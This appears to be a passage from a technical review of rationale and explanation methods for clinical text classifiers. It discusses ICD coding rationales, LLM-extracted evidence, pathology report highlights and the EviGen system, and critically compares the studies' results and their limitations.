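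The causal model assumes that the label depends on the selected tokens, which is also less suitable for medical records than for reviews. An annotator could rate a beer from a few marked phrases, but doctors did not diagnose these patients from six billing codes. A code's score measures its effect on the model's prediction. That may be enough to find patients who should have their eyes examined, but a doctor who wants to prevent the disease needs to know which conditions damage the retina.

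### Scattered evidence, templates and administrative entries

A beer reviewer usually describes the smell in one place, but the evidence in a medical record may be in notes written years apart. This is the case in an example of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from *EviGen* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), where one note records that the child was born at 32 weeks and another records ADHD in his father, brother and sister. A penalty for fragmented selections would discourage a selector from keeping both, so a model for medical records has to do without this penalty, which helped considerably on the beer reviews.

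Medical records can also be long. The ADHD records used by Li, Burre and colleagues average 108,000 tokens per child. Flipping 5 per cent of these tokens for the causal penalty would require 5,400 extra predictions per child in every pass through the training data. Scoring whole passages would require fewer predictions, but a passage may contain both relevant and irrelevant information.

Medical records also contain repeated codes, since a patient with diabetes may receive the same code at many visits. Duplicate codes can all get a causal score of zero, just as two phrases that each praise a beer's smell can. This probably matters in the claims data, since the printed illustration shows only one copy of any code that occurs several times in a row.

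About 10 per cent of the claims entries are administrative, such as codes for office visits. That is roughly 12 per patient, twice as many as the selector may keep. Zhang and colleagues regard these entries as poor rationales because they reveal little about the course of a disease. The entries can still help prediction if sicker patients visit more often or see particular specialists. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a general survey of medical machine learning, cites studies in which hospital process data, the hospital system and the department strongly influenced predictions.

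Templates cause similar problems in written notes. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examines a classifier that sorts notes about chest X-rays by whether they report any abnormality. The phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" were correlated with the label "no finding", because normal notes often state that the examination showed no problems, while abnormal notes name the disease. Adding "chest examination" to every note did not change any note's correct label, but it increased recall for "no finding" by 2.1 per cent and reduced recall for abnormal notes by 2.2 per cent. These average effects are small, but the classifier also labelled one invented sentence "no finding" even though it stated that both the examination and the radiograph had shown disease.

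The most useful type of note also depends on the outcome being predicted. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020) found that discharge summaries were the most useful for predicting hospital readmission, and nursing notes for predicting death. Templated radiology and electrocardiogram reports were less useful. The study compared whole categories of notes, so it does not show which words in a discharge summary helped predict readmission.

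### Evidence for diagnostic codes

Hospital coders read each patient's notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), mainly for billing and record-keeping. The label is therefore closer to a judgement about a text than the label in the eye disease test is. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) had medically trained annotators mark the evidence for the codes in 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a hospital in Boston.

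The annotators could mark words, phrases or sentences, and each summary has about 36 marked passages for 15 codes. An earlier dataset, MDACE, has only 14 passages for about 12 codes, usually one per code. A model that selects a second valid mention of the same disease would lose precision on MDACE, but the new dataset often includes both.

These annotations are still an uncertain standard. One annotator marked all the summaries, and a second checked some codes in 13 of them. The second marked 80 per cent of the tokens the first had marked, but the first had marked only 44 per cent of the tokens the second chose. Their average token F1 was 53. The first annotator, whose marks serve as the standard, may therefore have missed a good deal of valid evidence.

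The annotators found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 assigned codes, or about 8 per cent. This happened most often with the code for a history of smoking. Li, Schlegel and colleagues attribute most of these cases to coding errors, though a coder may also have used another document in the patient's file. Either way, a selector that has to explain such a code can only choose words that happen to predict it.

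The table compares three sources of rationales with the human annotations in 64 summaries. Entity linking searches for direct mentions of a disease, such as "T2DM" for type 2 diabetes. The language models Gemini 2-Flash and LLaMA-3.3 received the summary and one of its codes, with instructions to extract the relevant passages. For the coding models CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, the rationales are the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights for each code.

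| Exact token match, per cent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | 9.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.3 | 51.5 | 30.1 |
| LLaMA-3.3 | 19.4 | 48.9 | 27.8 |
| CAML | 1.7 | 21.8 | 3.1 |
| LAAT | 2.7 | 37.3 | 5.0 |
| PLM-ICD | 2.3 | 31.8 | 4.3 |

The F1 scores make the attention weights look weaker than they are. PLM-ICD selected about 14 times as many tokens as the annotators had marked, so its F1 could not have exceeded 13 even if it had selected every marked token. But Gemini also had much higher recall, which does not penalise long selections, even though it selected less than a sixth as many tokens. Entity linking also did better than its score suggests, because it used a different coding scheme. For example, it assigned every mention of "fall" in one summary to the code for repeated falls, while the hospital had used the code for slipping.

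However, Gemini and LLaMA were given each code and searched for evidence for it, so their selections can be convincing without showing anything about why a coding model assigned it. Attention weights, by contrast, are part of the coding model. When PLM-ICD received only its 200 most heavily weighted tokens, or 11 to 16 per cent of the text, the precision of its highest-ranked codes fell by 10 per cent for the 50 most common codes and by 25 per cent for the full set. Those tokens contained much of the information the model needed, although few of them matched the human annotations.

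### Training on a language model's rationales

Li, Schlegel and colleagues then used Gemini's selections to train coding models in two ways. The first adds a term to PLM-ICD's loss that rewards high attention weights on the tokens Gemini selected. The second trains a network to label each token with the code it supports, or with no code. The two methods used different training sets, so the table gives a separate PLM-ICD baseline for each. Macro F1 for coding gives every code equal weight. The attention-based rationales contain 50 tokens per code.

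| Per cent | Coding, macro F1 | Rationales, token F1 | Rationales, passage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, full training set | 68.2 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| PLM-ICD with attention term | 67.9 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| PLM-ICD, 5,000 summaries | 61.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Token labelling, 5,000 summaries | 53.5 | 21.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | not tested | 29.4 | 18.2 |

The attention term changed little. Token labelling improved the rationales much more but lowered the coding score by nearly eight points. The network trained with token labelling also matched whole passages more often than Gemini did, although Gemini did better on individual tokens. Li, Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network learned patterns across many summaries and so found mentions that Gemini sometimes missed.

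Gemini's own selections improved when its instructions included human-annotated examples from five other summaries. Token F1 rose from 27.0 to 53.8 for high blood pressure and from 35.8 to 45.8 for long-term use of anticoagulants. Part of the gain may come from imitating the annotators' habits, including questionable ones. The examples for anticoagulants include aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs. In another summary, the annotators marked the same two drugs as evidence for the separate antiplatelet code.

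### Highlighted words in pathology reports

The largest of these tests, in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used 128,649 pathology reports from three American cancer registries and 99,125 human rationales. The task was to identify where in the body each cancer had started, from 69 possible sites. The rationales averaged 14 words and the reports nearly 600.

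The rationales came from routine quality control. A program labelled the reports, and specialists checked about 10 per cent of those it labelled with enough confidence. When a specialist disagreed with a label, they entered the correct site and highlighted the words that supported it. The rationales therefore came from reports that the program mislabelled with confidence, and these reports may not have been typical.

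Metzner and colleagues added each rationale to the training data as if it were a short report. As a control, they added the same number of additional full reports instead. They tested a language model pretrained on medical text, with and without a mechanism that gives attention weights to phrases.

| Accuracy / macro F1, per cent | Base model | With phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5 / 56.7 | 90.0 / 59.7 |
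| Reports and all 96,679 rationales | 88.8 / 57.1 | 90.4 / 61.7 |
| Reports and 94,176 filtered rationales | 89.0 / 58.6 | 90.4 / 62.0 |
| Reports and 80,950 filtered rationales | 88.8 / 58.0 | 90.4 / 61.0 |
| Reports and 96,679 more reports | 90.3 / 61.1 | 90.8 / 62.5 |

Adding more reports gave both models their best results, though the advantage over adding rationales was small for the model with phrase attention. Metzner and colleagues advise registries that want higher accuracy to label new reports instead of highlighting words in old ones. However, the experiment compares equal numbers of examples without accounting for the work each takes. Highlighting a few words may take little extra time when a specialist is already labelling the report, and the researchers agree collecting labels and highlights together is the best use of that time.

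The filter uses a version of the ERASER sufficiency score in which higher is better. A rationale scores 1 if the model is at least as confident in its prediction with the rationale alone as with the full report. The researchers removed rationales that scored below 0.2, or below 0.817 for a stricter filter. The lenient filter removed only 2,503 rationales, yet it raised the base model's macro F1 by 1.5 points, more than the 0.4 points gained by adding all the rationales in the first place. This suggests that some of these differences are due to chance variation between training runs.

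Results were more erratic when the researchers added up to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers. With 1,000 unfiltered rationales, the base model's F1 for kidney cancer fell from 52.1 to 43.2 per cent, but with the lenient filter it rose to 54.1. For thyroid cancer, 500 unfiltered rationales raised F1 from 0 to 22.2 per cent, while the strict filter raised it to only 4.4. Metzner and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is unreliable as a filter.

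One reason may be that the score depends on what the model has already learned. Sufficiency tended to be higher for common cancers, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model's greater confidence rather than better annotations. A low score can therefore mean that the model has not yet learned to recognise good evidence, in which case removing the rationale would discard an example it could have learned from.

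The researchers also trained the base model on the rationales alone and on the reports with the rationales removed. Accuracy on full test reports was 80.1 per cent after training on rationales, 88.1 after training on the remaining text and 88.5 after training on full reports. The first figure is low partly because the model was trained on texts of 14 words and tested on texts of several hundred. Training without the highlighted words worked almost as well as training on full reports, perhaps because the reports mention the site elsewhere or because other text is correlated with it. The model may still use such words when classifying the test reports, which included them.

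Training on reports and rationales together increased the overlap between the most heavily weighted words and the specialists' highlights. Adding more reports gave a similar overlap for the weights on single words and a smaller one for the weights on phrases. Metzner and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are a disputed measure of what a model uses, so the overlap is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

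### Clinicians as readers of rationales

Agreement with marked words only indirectly measures whether an explanation helps a clinician. Li, Schlegel and colleagues cite earlier studies of ICD coding in which physicians or other annotators rated how informative the selected passages were. These ratings measure how convincing a passage is, but a convincing passage can persuade a reader to accept a wrong code.

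EviGen, the system of Li, Burre and colleagues, produces a fuller explanation. It learns search queries that find passages useful for predicting an outcome, and a network makes the prediction from these passages. A standard attribution method then estimates how much each passage contributed. A language model writes an explanation with exact quotations, and the program checks that each quotation occurs in the record. In the ADHD example, the predicted probability is 0.84, with a contribution of 0.36 from the family history and 0.28 from the premature birth.

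Li, Burre and colleagues report that clinical reviewers preferred EviGen's rationales in a pilot usability study. The format makes it easy to check whether the record supports a quotation, but checking whether the system missed something would require reading the rest of a very long record.

The quotations do not establish causes either. EviGen selects passages because they predict the outcome, as ordinary rationalisation does. In the ADHD example, the language model supplied the claim that premature birth increases the risk by altering the development of the brain's white matter. The predictor learned only that certain passages tend to occur in the records of children who later receive the diagnosis. A clinician could therefore find a correct quotation beside a causal claim that the prediction does not support.
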